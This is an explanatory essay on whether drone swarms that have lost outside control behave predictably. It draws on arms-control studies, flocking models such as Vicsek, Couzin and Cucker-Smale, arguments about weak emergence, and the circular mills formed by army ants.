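# Can the group behaviour of drone swarms be predicted when no one outside controls them?

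## What a swarm without outside control is, and what unpredictable means

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, usually small aircraft, that coordinate with one another to reach a common goal. The idea comes from biology, where starlings turn together and ants find short routes to food although no bird or ant directs the rest. Armed forces hope to use swarms to search large areas, patrol borders and overwhelm air defences. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, counts at least eleven states that had announced military swarm programmes by 2021.

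A swarm without outside control is appealing partly because it can keep working after the radio link to its operators fails, as often happens in war due to jamming, terrain or water. The drones then rely only on their onboard programs, their sensor readings and any signals they exchange. Engineers, lawyers and arms-control researchers disagree about how well anyone can predict what such a swarm will do, partly because people call very different machines swarms and mean several different things by "unpredictable".

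A swarm without outside control receives no commands, corrections or abort signal from a human or computer outside the swarm. It still has instructions, because people wrote its software, chose its mission and set its limits before launch. A satellite navigation signal also comes from outside, but it only gives a drone its position. Jamming can cut off both outside control and satellite navigation.

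### What counts as a swarm

There is no agreed definition of a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), use a working definition of a system of several robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a goal collectively. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, also distinguishes swarms by communication and coordination inside the group. The experts whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite disagree about the minimum size, with some calling two robots a swarm and others requiring at least forty.

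This rules out much of what the press calls a swarm. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an external computer commanded every one of them and none responded to the others. *Drone swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021) describes two military cases in which the drones also did not coordinate with each other, and calls such formations "proto-swarms". In a Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy, several remotely controlled aircraft struck together. In the 2019 attacks by Yemeni rebels, one operator probably sent commands to many drones at once through a single application.

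If one drone is removed from a light show in mid-flight, the rest fly on as before and the picture has a hole in it. In a swarm, the neighbours change course or take over the missing drone's task, because what each drone does depends partly on what the others do. Anyone who has the flight plans can predict a light show, faults and weather aside, but no such set of plans exists for a swarm.

The distinction is still blurred in practice. Drones in a preprogrammed formation may carry sensors that keep them from colliding, so they respond to each other slightly. Outsiders also rarely see the algorithms. According to an annex on European research projects by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019), it is not always clear whether a project involves a swarm or just several robots. A video of a hundred drones in formation is therefore weak evidence that any of them coordinated.

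### How local rules make a group pattern

A local rule is an instruction that a drone follows using only what it senses or hears from nearby drones. The standard example comes from computer animation. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, Reynolds (1987) wanted to animate a flock of birds without drawing each bird's path by hand, so he gave every simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules. According to the International Society for Artificial Life, Aoki had independently developed a similar model while studying schools of fish. Reynolds used different names for the rules, but programmers now usually call them, in his order of precedence, separation, alignment and cohesion.

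1. Separation (collision avoidance): steer away from flockmates that are too close.
2. Alignment (velocity matching): adjust heading and speed towards those of nearby flockmates.
3. Cohesion (flock centering): steer towards the middle of the nearby flockmates.

Many later programs add the three up as a weighted sum. For drone $i$ at position $x_i$ with velocity $v_i$, a typical form of the acceleration is

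$$a_i = w_s \sum_{j \in N_i} \frac{x_i - x_j}{|x_i - x_j|^2} + w_a(\bar{v}_i - v_i) + w_c(\bar{x}_i - x_i)$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of neighbours within sensing range, the bars mark averages over those neighbours, and the three weights $w$ set how strongly each rule affects the drone. The first term grows as a neighbour gets closer. The second is zero when the drone moves as its neighbours do, and the third is zero when it is in the middle of them.

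Suppose a bird at the left edge of the flock swerves right to miss a tower. This shifts the average heading around its neighbours to the right, so they turn a little, and then their neighbours turn. The turn spreads across the whole flock, including birds that never came within sight of the tower. The flock can also part around an obstacle, because cohesion draws each bird towards those nearby rather than towards the centre of the whole flock. If the two halves stay within range, they can close up again behind the obstacle. The rules don't mention a flock turning or parting. Researchers call this emergent behaviour, meaning a pattern of the whole group that arises from interactions and is not written in any single drone's rules.

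Some authors make difficulty of prediction part of the definition of emergent behaviour. Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, uses a definition in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022) that includes being behaviour one "cannot easily" predict from the parts. The claim that emergent behaviour is hard to predict is then true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. A definition without this condition is better because it leaves the question open, and some emergent patterns are easy to foresee once someone has watched the rules run. Anyone who has seen a few of Reynolds's simulations knows that the next one will probably produce a flock.

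We can know that a swarm will flock without knowing where it will go. Reynolds wrote every rule in his simulations himself, yet he describes "unexpected, pleasant surprises" and, as deadlines approached, unexpected annoyances. He complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own". The flock's behaviour depends heavily on the sensing range and the weights given to the rules. With a short range the flock tends to break into pieces, and with weak cohesion it drifts apart. Some of these changes are abrupt, and physicists call them phase transitions.

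### Four ways to organise a swarm

Flocking is only one way to coordinate drones. Verbruggen distinguishes four forms of organisation, which differ in what happens when the drones lose their link to the operator.

With a central leader, one drone in the swarm receives the operator's commands and assigns a task to each of the others. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control. Planners can predict the group's behaviour more easily than with the other forms, and the leader finds good-enough solutions quickly, but the computation is heavy and orders are slow to reach every drone. If only the operator's link fails, the leader can carry on with its last orders and the swarm stays about as predictable as it was. Losing the leader is far worse, but designers can provide for it with a succession rule. For example, the drone with the lowest tail number or the highest altitude could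 take over, provided it has the necessary equipment. Such a rule could fail if the swarm has split into two groups out of each other's range, because each group may appoint its own leader and the two may work against each other.

A hierarchy puts several squad leaders between the operator and the other drones, so losing one leader disables at most one squad. Commands take longer to reach the lower layers as the group grows, and one expert whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli interviewed thought the arrangement worked best in small groups.

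Under consensus, the drones have no leader and exchange messages until they agree, often through a vote or an auction. In a simple auction, each drone broadcasts its distance to a target and the nearest one takes the job. This needs no operator, and losing any one drone doesn't stop it. But it depends on messages between drones, and each drone bids using only the information it has, so a lost or false bid can change which drone goes to which target.

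Emergent coordination can work without messages, with each drone reacting to the neighbours it senses, as the boids do. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli liken it to a jazz ensemble, in which musicians respond to what the others play. A swarm of this kind can keep working after losing both the operator's link and the radio links between its members, as long as its sensors can still pick out the neighbours. However, its group behaviour is hard to predict. Engineers know what each drone can do because they designed it, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that predicting the collective is "incredibly difficult", and the experts in their focus group thought it might be possible only in limited circumstances.

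The designs that suffer least from lost contact tend to be those whose group behaviour is hardest to predict. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rank control architectures on five attributes, including resilience and predictability, and find that none does best on all five. Their rankings are relative judgements based on the literature and interviews, not on measurements of swarms. They also describe a partial solution, which they call behavioural control. Every drone carries a library of programmed behaviours, such as "search" and "track", and the swarm runs one of them at a time. This makes the swarm's responses easier to predict, except in situations the library does not cover.

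Real designs can mix these forms, for instance by using consensus to share data and a leader to set the route. Many roboticists would not call a centrally led group a swarm, but Verbruggen includes such groups because policy debates do.

### What an operator can influence, and what survives

A survey by Kolling and colleagues, which Verbruggen draws on, lists four ways an operator in contact with a swarm can influence it. How each one works determines the effect of losing contact.

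| Way of influencing the swarm | Example | After loss of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Switch behaviour | Choose a tactic from a prepared "playbook" | The operator can no longer switch; any switches programmed before launch still operate |
| Change parameters | Alter the minimum distance between drones, or how readily they change a vote | The last values stay in force |
| Steer a member | Fly one drone by remote control so that others respond to it | Steering stops, and the others respond to whatever that drone does next |
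| Alter the environment | Add a virtual "pheromone" that marks an area as searched, a simulated predator, or a beacon | No new virtual signals arrive; a beacon already on the ground keeps transmitting while it lasts |

When a swarm loses its communication link, people can no longer send it commands, but the limits they set before launch still apply because they are in the drones' own software. The US Air Force encountered this distinction when it began to test Perdix, a swarm of 103 micro-drones. Planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, as they would for any aircraft, but none could exist because the drones worked out their paths in flight. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the planners had to move from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box", a bounded region within which the drones could fly wherever their algorithms directed them. Time limits work in the same way, as does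 a standing instruction to return to base if the link is lost.

How much such limits guarantee depends on the drone's sensors. A drone with a false position fix may stay inside the wrong area. The limits and playbooks also date from launch or earlier. Verbruggen points out that a playbook reflects the intentions of its designers, who may not have foreseen what the operator wants that day.

An operator in contact with a swarm does not have complete control either. The operator can send signals to the drones, but the swarm is not a separate thing that can receive an order, so its response as a group is always indirect. Verbruggen cites some researchers who doubt that an operator could reliably abort a mission once a swarm had begun to act dangerously. Even the playbooks come mostly from trial and error. Programmers change the algorithm a little and run it again until the group does what they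 want, but they usually have no proof that the behaviour will appear under conditions they haven't tried.

### Several meanings of "unpredictable"

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define the predictability of an AI system as the degree to which one can say what it will do. They add that both correct and incorrect outcomes can be unpredictable. For example, a swarm that takes a route nobody expected is unpredictable, even if the route is a good one.

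The question of whether a swarm's behaviour can be predicted has several versions. For example, twenty drones might lose contact with their operator while searching a valley for a crashed aircraft.

- The path of one drone. Nobody can say where drone 7 will be in ten minutes, because that depends on what its neighbours find and on small gusts of wind.
- The behaviour of the group. Will the twenty drones cover the whole valley within an hour, and will they stay together? One might answer this well without being able to trace a single path.
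- The outcome in an environment that nobody foresaw. Smoke fills the valley and the cameras can no longer pick out neighbouring drones. Forecasts from tests in clear air may now be worthless.
- Behaviour that surprises the designers although it follows from their rules. The drones start to circle a lake, each following the one in front, and do not stop. Every program is running as written.

In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a UNIDIR study of predictability in military AI, Arthur Holland Michel draws a distinction that applies across this list. UNIDIR complained in *Mystery Machines* (2020) of "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. Technical predictability, in Holland Michel's sense, is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate its individual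 actions in a particular deployment. A drone that maps tunnels may be technically excellent and still operationally unpredictable, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels or, therefore, which way it will turn.

Any autonomous system, even a single drone, has some operational unpredictability. A swarm adds interactions between drones. Each drone is part of the others' environment, so a situation that nobody foresaw can arise inside the group even when nothing unusual happens outside it. Testing can reduce this unpredictability but not remove it. UNIDIR (2021), in its summary of a later study on data, says that autonomous systems will be liable to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". This claim is about the next particular failure, and is compatible with a good estimate of how often failures happen.

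Predictable drones can form an unpredictable swarm, and the reverse is also possible. Verbruggen writes that engineers can check that each drone meets its specification but cannot validate the swarm as a collective from the programming of its members. This is right for many properties, such as whether the group stays together or whether two drones attack the same target, but too strong for some others. If every drone reliably stays inside the box, so does the swarm, whatever pattern it forms. Engineers can establish that no drone in the swarm will ever do a particular thing by checking each drone separately, provided each check allows for everything the drone's neighbours might do. This is one reason limits set before launch are more useful than their simplicity suggests.

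### The positions

The peace and security scholar Michael Klare takes the most alarming view. In *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?*, he argues that armed swarms might jointly adopt tactics that nobody programmed into any of the devices, possibly including attacks on civilian infrastructure or on communications used for nuclear forces. He doubts that drones would follow an instruction to return to base once contact was lost, because the "group-mind" might override it. He cites limited test data, without naming the tests, and the 2021 report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He quotes the report's warning about "untested complexities of interaction" between autonomous weapons and adds his own interpretation that this means emergent behaviour.

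This mixes the claim that interactions can produce group behaviour no one wrote down with the claim that a swarm could form a plan against its instructions. Reynolds's flocks already show the first. The second would require drones whose software composes its own plans, which flocking rules and auctions cannot do. But a failsafe could fail even if the swarm had no plan. If collision avoidance takes precedence over the order to return, as it does over everything else in Reynolds's scheme, a crowd of drones could keep one another away from the landing site until their batteries ran out.

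Others share Klare's concern in milder forms. Colijn and Podar (2025) list "emergent behaviors that escape human control" among the systematic risks of autonomous weapons in general in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, and say that rigorous testing does not remove the danger. Hälterlein argues that a swarm modelled on nature inherits nature's risks along with its advantages. He draws on military and technical documents, mainly American, so his work is better evidence of how people think about swarms than of how swarms behave.

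Verbruggen argues, on more technical grounds, that decentralised swarms, especially emergent ones, are the hardest to control. Mathematical proofs about the collective often fail to hold in practice because real drones do not act in step, programmers add randomness to stop them all doing the same thing at once, and no drone knows the state of the whole swarm. Tests take place mostly in simulations or controlled laboratory conditions, without the noise that causes much of the unpredictability. Yet Verbruggen concludes that verification is "not fundamentally impossible" and that researchers might solve the problem. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found experts split on the same point. Some participants in the 2016 UN talks on autonomous weapons called swarms inherently unpredictable, whereas several researchers thought that simple emergent behaviours were predictable and detailed ones much less so.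 In 2020 there seemed to be no general method for deriving group behaviour from individual rules.

Trusilo, writing for the Lieber Institute, suggests that the behaviour of single drones may become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable at reaching its objective, partly because an enemy cannot anticipate the drones either. Whether a swarm counts as predictable then depends on whether one assesses the single drones or the whole swarm. The argument is coherent, and the valley search shows how it could be true. However, Trusilo presents it as a possibility, using Halcon's Hunter 2-S, a commercial swarming drone, as an example, and gives no measurements. The argument also covers only the stated objective. A swarm could destroy its target every time and still vary a good deal in what else it hits on the way, which is at least as important for a legal review.

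Finally, on one view, most systems now called swarms are too simple to raise the question. Verbruggen held in 2021 that the formations then in use on battlefields were preprogrammed or remotely controlled, and that no one had yet built a true autonomous swarm. If that is still so, reports of their success or failure provide almost no evidence about emergent behaviour. This judgement applied to the machines of 2021, so it has to be checked again for each later system by asking whether any drone changed its behaviour in response to another.

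## What mathematical models prove about groups that follow local rules

There may be no general method for deriving a swarm's behaviour from the rules its drones follow, but physicists and mathematicians have worked out how groups behave under a few very simple sets of rules. In some models, the group settles on a common velocity whatever state it starts in, so that outcome is predictable. In others, the group can end up in either of two quite different patterns under the same rules and settings, so knowing these is not enough to predict which pattern will form.

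### A single rule and a threshold

The best-known model dates from 1995, when Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel Type of Phase Transition in a System of Self-Driven Particles*, reduced flocking to one rule. Every particle moves at the same constant speed. At each time step it takes the average heading of all particles within a radius $r$, itself included, and adds a random error:

$$\theta_i(t+1) = \arctan\frac{\langle \sin\theta(t)\rangle_r}{\langle \cos\theta(t)\rangle_r} + \Delta\theta_i$$

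The angle brackets mark averages over the particles within $r$. The error $\Delta\theta_i$ is a random number between $-\eta/2$ and $\eta/2$, so $\eta$ measures the noise. The formula averages sines and cosines because headings wrap around at 360 degrees. The plain average of 350 and 10 degrees, for example, is 180, which points backwards.

In an example without noise, a drone heading 10 degrees has two neighbours, heading 20 and 90 degrees. The sines of the three headings average 0.505 and the cosines 0.642. Their ratio is 0.79, so the drone turns to about 38 degrees. If the neighbour heading 90 degrees is just beyond the range $r$, only the headings of 10 and 20 count, and the drone turns to 15 degrees. A difference of a few centimetres in that neighbour's distance can therefore change the drone's next heading by 23 degrees, which affects which neighbours it will have later.

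If two drones fly in exactly opposite directions, the sines and cosines of their headings both average zero and the formula gives 0/0. *Comment on "Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles"* calls this breakdown fairly probable and suggests fixes, such as keeping the old heading. Exact cancellation should be rare when headings can take any value, but nearly opposite headings also cause problems. A drone heading 0 degrees turns to about 90 if its one neighbour is at 179, but to about 270, the opposite direction, if the neighbour is at 181, so small sensor errors can ruin a forecast of one drone's path.

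The group as a whole is easier to forecast. Vicsek and colleagues described it with a single number, the order parameter:

$$v_a = \frac{1}{Nv}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{v}_i\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of particles, $v$ their speed and $\mathbf{v}_i$ the velocity of particle $i$. The order parameter is 1 when all the particles move in the same direction and near 0 when their headings are scattered. It is 0.82 for the three drones above before they turn.

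The physicists simulated 300 particles in a square whose opposite edges join, so a particle leaving on the right comes back on the left. At low density and low noise, the particles formed small groups, each moving in its own direction. At high density and high noise, they moved almost at random. At high density and low noise, they all ended up moving in the same direction, although the rule favours no particular direction.

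The group moves from disorder to order through a phase transition. For large groups at one density, Vicsek and colleagues put the critical noise $\eta_c$ at about 2.9 radians, which means errors of up to 83 degrees to either side. As noise falls below this threshold, the order parameter, a measure of alignment, grows roughly as $(\eta_c - \eta)^{0.45}$. The rise is continuous but steep, so a group with noise 1 percent below the threshold already has more than a third of the alignment of a group 10 percent below it. Raising the density at fixed noise increases alignment in a similar way.

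This evidence comes from simulations, not a proof. The value of 2.9 is an extrapolation to an infinitely large group, and in smaller groups the threshold shifts with size. Near the threshold, the simulated groups settled slowly and fluctuated widely. A planner could use the model to predict that a swarm well below the threshold will align, but would have much less basis for predicting what a swarm of forty drones near the threshold will do.

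### The same rules with a different history

Vicsek's particles neither avoid nor attract one another. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2002), in *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups*, included both tendencies in a model of fish schools and bird flocks. Each simulated animal follows Reynolds's three rules at different distances. Separation applies to the nearest neighbours, alignment to those farther away, and cohesion to those farther still. Separation overrides the other two rules, which have equal weight. The animal cannot see directly behind itself, it makes small random errors, and its turning speed is limited.

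With these rules a hundred animals form a disordered cluster, a ring that rotates around an empty centre (biologists call this milling), or one of two kinds of parallel group, one looser than the other. The size of the zones largely determines which. In one experiment the biologists slowly widened the alignment zone and then narrowed it again, measuring its radius in units of the avoidance distance. They averaged fifteen runs:

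| Radius of the alignment zone | Group while the zone widens | Group while the zone narrows |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.5 | Cluster | Cluster |
| About 1.5 to 2.5 | Milling ring | Parallel group |
| Above about 2.5 | Parallel group | Parallel group |

In the middle row, identical animals with identical settings behave differently depending on what the group did before, an effect physicists call hysteresis. The animals have no memory, so the group's past affects how they move next only through their present positions and headings.

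Suppose two drone swarms follow such rules, and fog shortens the radius within which each drone can make out its neighbours' headings. The first swarm flies into thin fog, which cuts the radius from 4 to 2, and stays in formation. The second flies through thick fog first, where the radius drops to 1 and the formation dissolves into a cluster. When it comes out into equally thin fog, its drones start to circle. An engineer with the complete software and a fog reading from each site could not tell which swarm is circling without also knowing what each had been doing earlier, and an operator who has lost contact doesn't have that information.

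Hysteresis therefore prevents prediction from the rules alone, but not from the rules and the group's state together. Designers may also be able to avoid hysteresis. Couzin and colleagues found that the range of settings that produce a ring shrinks to almost nothing when the animals in their model can see all the way round. All-round cameras might have the same effect on drone swarms, if drones behave like the model.

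The cause of the hysteresis remained unclear until Chan and Kanso (2025), in *Noise-Induced Collective Memory in Schooling Fish*, went back to the model. One possible explanation was that the ring and the parallel school are both permanently stable over a range of settings, like a ball that can rest in either of two valleys. They argue instead that there is only one valley at any setting, and that it moves when the alignment radius passes a threshold. They simulated 300 groups from random starts at each setting. With a radius of 2.8 or less, every group ended up milling, and with 3.4 or more every group ended up schooling in parallel. At 3.1 about half did each. A simple equation for the polarisation $P$, which is the same quantity as Vicsek's order parameter, reproduces the pattern:

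$$dP = rP(1-P)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

Here $r$ is the alignment radius minus the threshold, and the last term is random noise of strength $\sigma$. If $r$ is positive, $P$ drifts towards 1 (schooling), and if $r$ is negative, it drifts towards 0 (milling). Near the threshold the drift is so weak that the group stays in its old pattern for a long time. On this account, collective memory is only this slow change, and the old pattern would stop affecting a group left alone for long enough.

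Chan and Kanso chose this equation because it behaves like the simulations. They did not derive it from the rules of the individual fish, so the explanation is well supported but unproved. The explanation may also make little practical difference. At the lowest noise they tried, schools that were already parallel stayed parallel for the whole run as the radius shrank, even at settings where every group that started randomly had milled. If a drone's battery lasts half an hour, a pattern that takes several hours to fade would last the whole flight.

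The history effect was strongest at a moderate noise level, close to the one Couzin and colleagues had used. When Chan and Kanso doubled that level, the ring and nearly all of the history effect disappeared. More random error in each fish therefore made the group's pattern easier to predict from its settings. A drone designer could in principle add noise to remove the influence of a swarm's history, but Couzin and colleagues found that noisier groups are also more likely to break up.

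### When agreement is certain

The strongest guarantees come from a model by Cucker and Smale (2007), in *Emergent Behavior in Flocks*. Each bird continually adjusts its velocity towards the velocities of all the others, giving more weight to those nearby. In continuous time, for bird $i$ at position $x_i$ with velocity $v_i$,

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \sum_{j} \frac{K}{(c^2 + |x_i - x_j|^2)^{\beta}}\,(v_j - v_i)$$

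where $K$ and $c$ are positive constants and $\beta$ sets how fast influence fades with distance. The theorem in *Emergent behavior in flocks* has two cases.

- If $\beta < 1/2$, the birds' velocities converge to a common velocity and the distances between them stay bounded, whatever their starting positions and velocities.
- If $\beta \geq 1/2$, the same happens provided that the starting positions and velocities satisfy an explicit inequality. Roughly, the more spread out the birds are, the more alike their velocities have to be. If the inequality fails, the flock may disperse.

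At long range the influence falls off as distance to the power $-2\beta$, so the dividing line is an influence that halves when the distance doubles. Cucker and Smale show where it comes from with just two birds flying apart on a line. In a simplified version of the model, if $x$ is the gap between them and $v$ the speed at which it grows, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -\frac{v}{(1+x^2)^{\beta}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dv}{dx} = -\frac{1}{(1+x^2)^{\beta}}$$

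Each extra unit of separation reduces the birds' relative speed, by less and less as the gap grows. The birds eventually match velocities if their starting relative speed is less than the total reduction that an endless separation could produce. For $\beta \leq 1/2$ this total is infinite, so they always do. For $\beta = 1$, with both birds starting from the same point, it is $\pi/2$, or about 1.571. Birds that begin to separate at a speed of 1.5 end up flying side by side about 14 units apart. If they begin at 1.6, less than 7 percent faster, they never match velocities, and the gap keeps growing at about 0.03.

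Ha and Tadmor (2008), who treat a very large flock as a kind of fluid, state the requirement more generally. The weakest influence between any two members must fade slowly enough that its total over time grows without limit.

When the guarantee holds, an observer who knows the birds' starting velocities can calculate the flock's final heading without running a simulation. Any two birds pull on each other equally hard, so the flock's average velocity never changes. The velocity they all end up sharing must therefore be the average of their starting velocities.

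This certainty depends on the assumption that every bird influences every other, however far apart they are. A drone's radio or camera has a limited range, beyond which the influence is zero, so the total difference in velocity that can be removed as the drones move apart is finite. Agreement then depends on the starting state again, for any choice of $\beta$. Cucker and Smale point out that the earlier convergence proofs for Vicsek's rule, which does have a limited range, assume instead that the birds stay sufficiently connected throughout the flight. This leaves open whether the swarm will split (fragmentation), which is what the operator wants to know.

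Real drones also correct their course at intervals rather than continuously, and the proof then needs an extra condition that keeps the corrections small. In an example from Cucker and Smale, two birds overcorrect by each adopting the other's velocity at every step, so they swap velocities for ever and never match.

### Outcomes that only a simulation reveals

Most sets of rules have no such theorem, and some writers think that many group outcomes never could have one. The philosopher Mark Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a state of a whole system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules of the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by working through the steps one after another. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell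 comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, grows and throws off debris in all directions. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it, which showed that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

Darley (1994) argued in *Emergent Phenomena and Complexity* that even perfect knowledge and understanding of an emergent system may give us no predictive information, and that simulation is the best way to predict what it will do.

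But a simulation is a prediction if it finishes before the event, and a computer can run many simple flocking models much faster than drones fly. Bedau accepts this, and writes that we could predict such a system with certainty if we knew its rules and all the external conditions. In practice we don't know all the external conditions, which for a swarm include every gust of wind. For drones, this is a bigger obstacle than the lack of a shortcut around simulation. A faster computer doesn't provide the missing wind data, but it can simulate the swarm a thousand times with different made-up gusts and count how often each result occurs.

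Counting results in this way gives averages and frequencies, which the simulation-only argument does not rule out. Bedau's own example is the glider, a pattern of five cells that travels across the grid. In general, nobody can tell by inspection whether a given random starting pattern will soon produce a glider, but anyone can run many random patterns, measure how often gliders appear, and find that most patterns do produce one.

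Israeli and Goldenfeld ran a more direct test in a physics paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They studied 256 simple rules for a row of black and white cells, some of which seem to allow no shortcut for predicting the pattern, to see whether tracking groups of cells would give a simpler rule. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. But if one groups its cells in threes and calls a group black only when all three cells are black, the groups follow a trivial rule in which a group stays black only if both its neighbours were also black. Solid black stretches therefore shrink steadily from both ends, and one can predict when each will vanish without following the individual cells.

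Israeli and Goldenfeld found some blurring of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules. This number overstates the method's usefulness, because many of the blurred rules are as complicated as the originals and a few are too simple to be of use. For rule 110, which provably has no shortcut in full detail, one blurred version shows only that a certain five-cell combination never appears after the start. Still, the result shows that a system with no shortcut for its details can have one for some coarser property. Whether a shortcut exists for the quantity that an operator cares about, such as the area a swarm has searched, has to be checked case by case.

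In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Nora Berenstain argues that a state counts as weakly emergent only if the group-level states can also be described more briefly than by listing them all. On her definition, any emergent pattern can be summarised, but a summary of the pattern is not a forecast of it.

Some bounds can be derived without simulation. A drone with a top speed of 20 metres per second cannot be more than 12 kilometres from its starting point after ten minutes, whatever its neighbours do. But the fact that the R pentomino stops growing is also a bound, and Bedau uses it as his prime example of something that only simulation reveals. He concedes that he has no proof that simulation is necessary here, and that most such claims rest on nobody having found a shortcut. The argument thus rules out a quick derivation of some bounds as well as of details, and the bounds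 it doesn't rule out tend to be crude.

An average can also be misleading. At Chan and Kanso's threshold, half the groups had a polarisation near 1 and half near 0, so the average of about one half describes hardly any of them. A useful forecast there would give the chance of each pattern. Rare outcomes need even more care, because an exception could occur in one run out of a hundred on average and still not appear in 300 runs.

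### From the model to the machine

A theorem about a flock is certain only for flocks that meet its assumptions, and these models make strong assumptions. Vicsek's particles are points that can pass through one another, and they all update at the same instant. They move in a square whose edges are joined, so they cannot leave and their density stays constant. Couzin and colleagues note that without attraction, any error at all would stop such particles from staying together as a group. In open air they would spread out until they had no neighbours to align with. Someone who applied the threshold to a real swarm without allowing for this could predict an orderly formation when the drones would scatter.

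The models may not fit even the animals that inspired them. Real fish in tanks switch back and forth between milling and schooling, but Chan and Kanso do not establish whether the mechanism they found causes this. They propose measuring the switches in live schools and comparing them with each model. Experiments on locusts have raised doubts about whether locusts follow an alignment rule at all.

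Drone designers have one advantage over biologists because they write the rules and don't have to infer them. They can choose how strongly a drone weighs a distant neighbour, and could set $\beta$ below one half if every drone could receive every other drone's velocity. They can then use a proof to work out what the radio links have to achieve. Designers can also use models to discover behaviour they had not thought of. If a ring appears in a simulation with ordinary flocking rules, they have a reason to look for rings in flight tests. But if no ring appears, that is weak evidence that the drones won't form one, because wind, message delays and sensor faults affect the real swarm even when the equations leave them out.

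## What animal groups show about collective failure

Engineers copy ants, fish and locusts because these animals coordinate in large numbers despite limited individual abilities. Army ants are nearly blind, yet they build bridges out of their own bodies. Nautilus compares them to swarms of "cheap, dumb robots". The University of Konstanz's *Scientists rewrite the rules of swarming locusts* suggests that robot swarms and autonomous vehicles might benefit from algorithms based on how locusts march.

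Animal groups also fail, sometimes fatally, even when no member is defective. Each ant or fish follows a rule that normally serves it well, but the group is harmed because they all follow it. Engineers who program drones with the same rule may reproduce the failure.

### Ants that march in a circle

An army ant on the move leaves a scent trail and follows the scent of the ants ahead. According to Discover Wildlife, the scent gets stronger as more ants use the trail. Trusting a trail is usually wise, and *Conditional Use of Social and Private Information Guides House-Hunting Ants*, which deals with a different kind of ant, gives several reasons: trails come from nest-mates with the same interests, they fade quickly and so are up to date, and ants lay more scent towards better targets.

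The rule fails when a group of ants loses the main column, for instance because the trail is broken. The ants in front have no scent to follow, so they wander. If one of them finds scent that its own group has just laid, it follows it, and the ants behind do the same. The trail is now a closed loop. Every lap adds scent, which makes the loop more attractive than any faint trail leading away. Fresh scent normally means that a trail leads somewhere, but this trail is fresh only because the lost ants keep walking on it.

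The result is a circular mill, the same pattern as the ring formed by Couzin's simulated fish. The biologist Frédéric Delsuc, quoted in the New Statesman, wrote that the ants run in a dense circle until they all die of exhaustion. He added that mills also form in the laboratory. Couzin and Franks found in 2003 that ants there move in disorder for a while, then settle on one direction at random. Someone who knew the rules could therefore predict the circle but not which way it would turn.

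In 1921, a naturalist in British Guiana (now Guyana) described an ant mill 1,200 feet (about 366 metres) around. The column was six ants wide in many places, and most of the ants were carrying eggs or larvae as if moving to a new nest. They walked at 5 to 7 centimetres a second. The naturalist reckoned that a lap took about two and a half hours, although at those speeds a steady march would take one and a half to two. The day before, people at the research station had killed about three-quarters of the colony with chemicals, so the circle formed in a severely disturbed group.

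The ants were still circling at midnight, and by the second morning many had dropped their loads. Then a few exhausted ants strayed off along a beach. Others followed their scent, and what was left of the army went into the jungle. So a mill does not always kill all its members, and this one ended because some ants stopped following the trail properly. In Chan and Kanso's simulations of fish, more random error also made the ring disappear.

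Sightings of circular mills in ants seem to be uncommon. In *A unique case of circular milling in ants*, Schneirla (1944) analysed a mill of *Eciton praedator* on Barro Colorado Island in Panama and compared it with milling in fish and the circular trails of processionary caterpillars.

*Army ants trapped by their evolutionary history* (Delsuc, 2003) offers an explanation for why natural selection has not removed these deadly mills. Delsuc argues that they come with the "army ant syndrome", the set of inherited adaptations that make up the army ants' way of life. On this account, the ants cannot easily lose the mill without losing the trail-following they rely on for food.

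The army ant family tree has since become less certain. Brady, Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *The rise of army ants and their relatives*, used eleven genes and found only weak support for all army ants descending from a single army-ant ancestor. If the army-ant syndrome evolved more than once, the mill is less likely to be an accident inherited within one lineage and more likely to be a result of the rule the ants follow, which would make that rule riskier to copy.

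Ancestry cannot explain mills in general, because unrelated animals also form them. Sendova-Franks, Franks and Worley (2018), in *Plant–animal worms round themselves up in circular mills on the beach*, found mills among small marine worms that live on the products of algae inside their bodies, and suggest that circling gathers the worms into dense films that help the algae photosynthesise. A pattern that kills ants may therefore be useful to worms. Similarly, a ring of drones is a failure only if the mission required them to go somewhere else.

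### False alarms and copied mistakes

A bird that sees its neighbours take off usually benefits from taking off too. *When to use social information* gives the flight of others as an example of a cue that warns of danger. Information from others is easier to get than information an animal gathers itself, but *Sequential phenotypic constraints on social information use in wild baboons* notes that it is more likely to be out of date or wrong.

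Birds do better to accept many false alarms than to risk being caught. If being caught is a hundred times as bad for a bird as fleeing needlessly, it should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 percent. A flock could then be behaving sensibly even if most of its escapes were false alarms.

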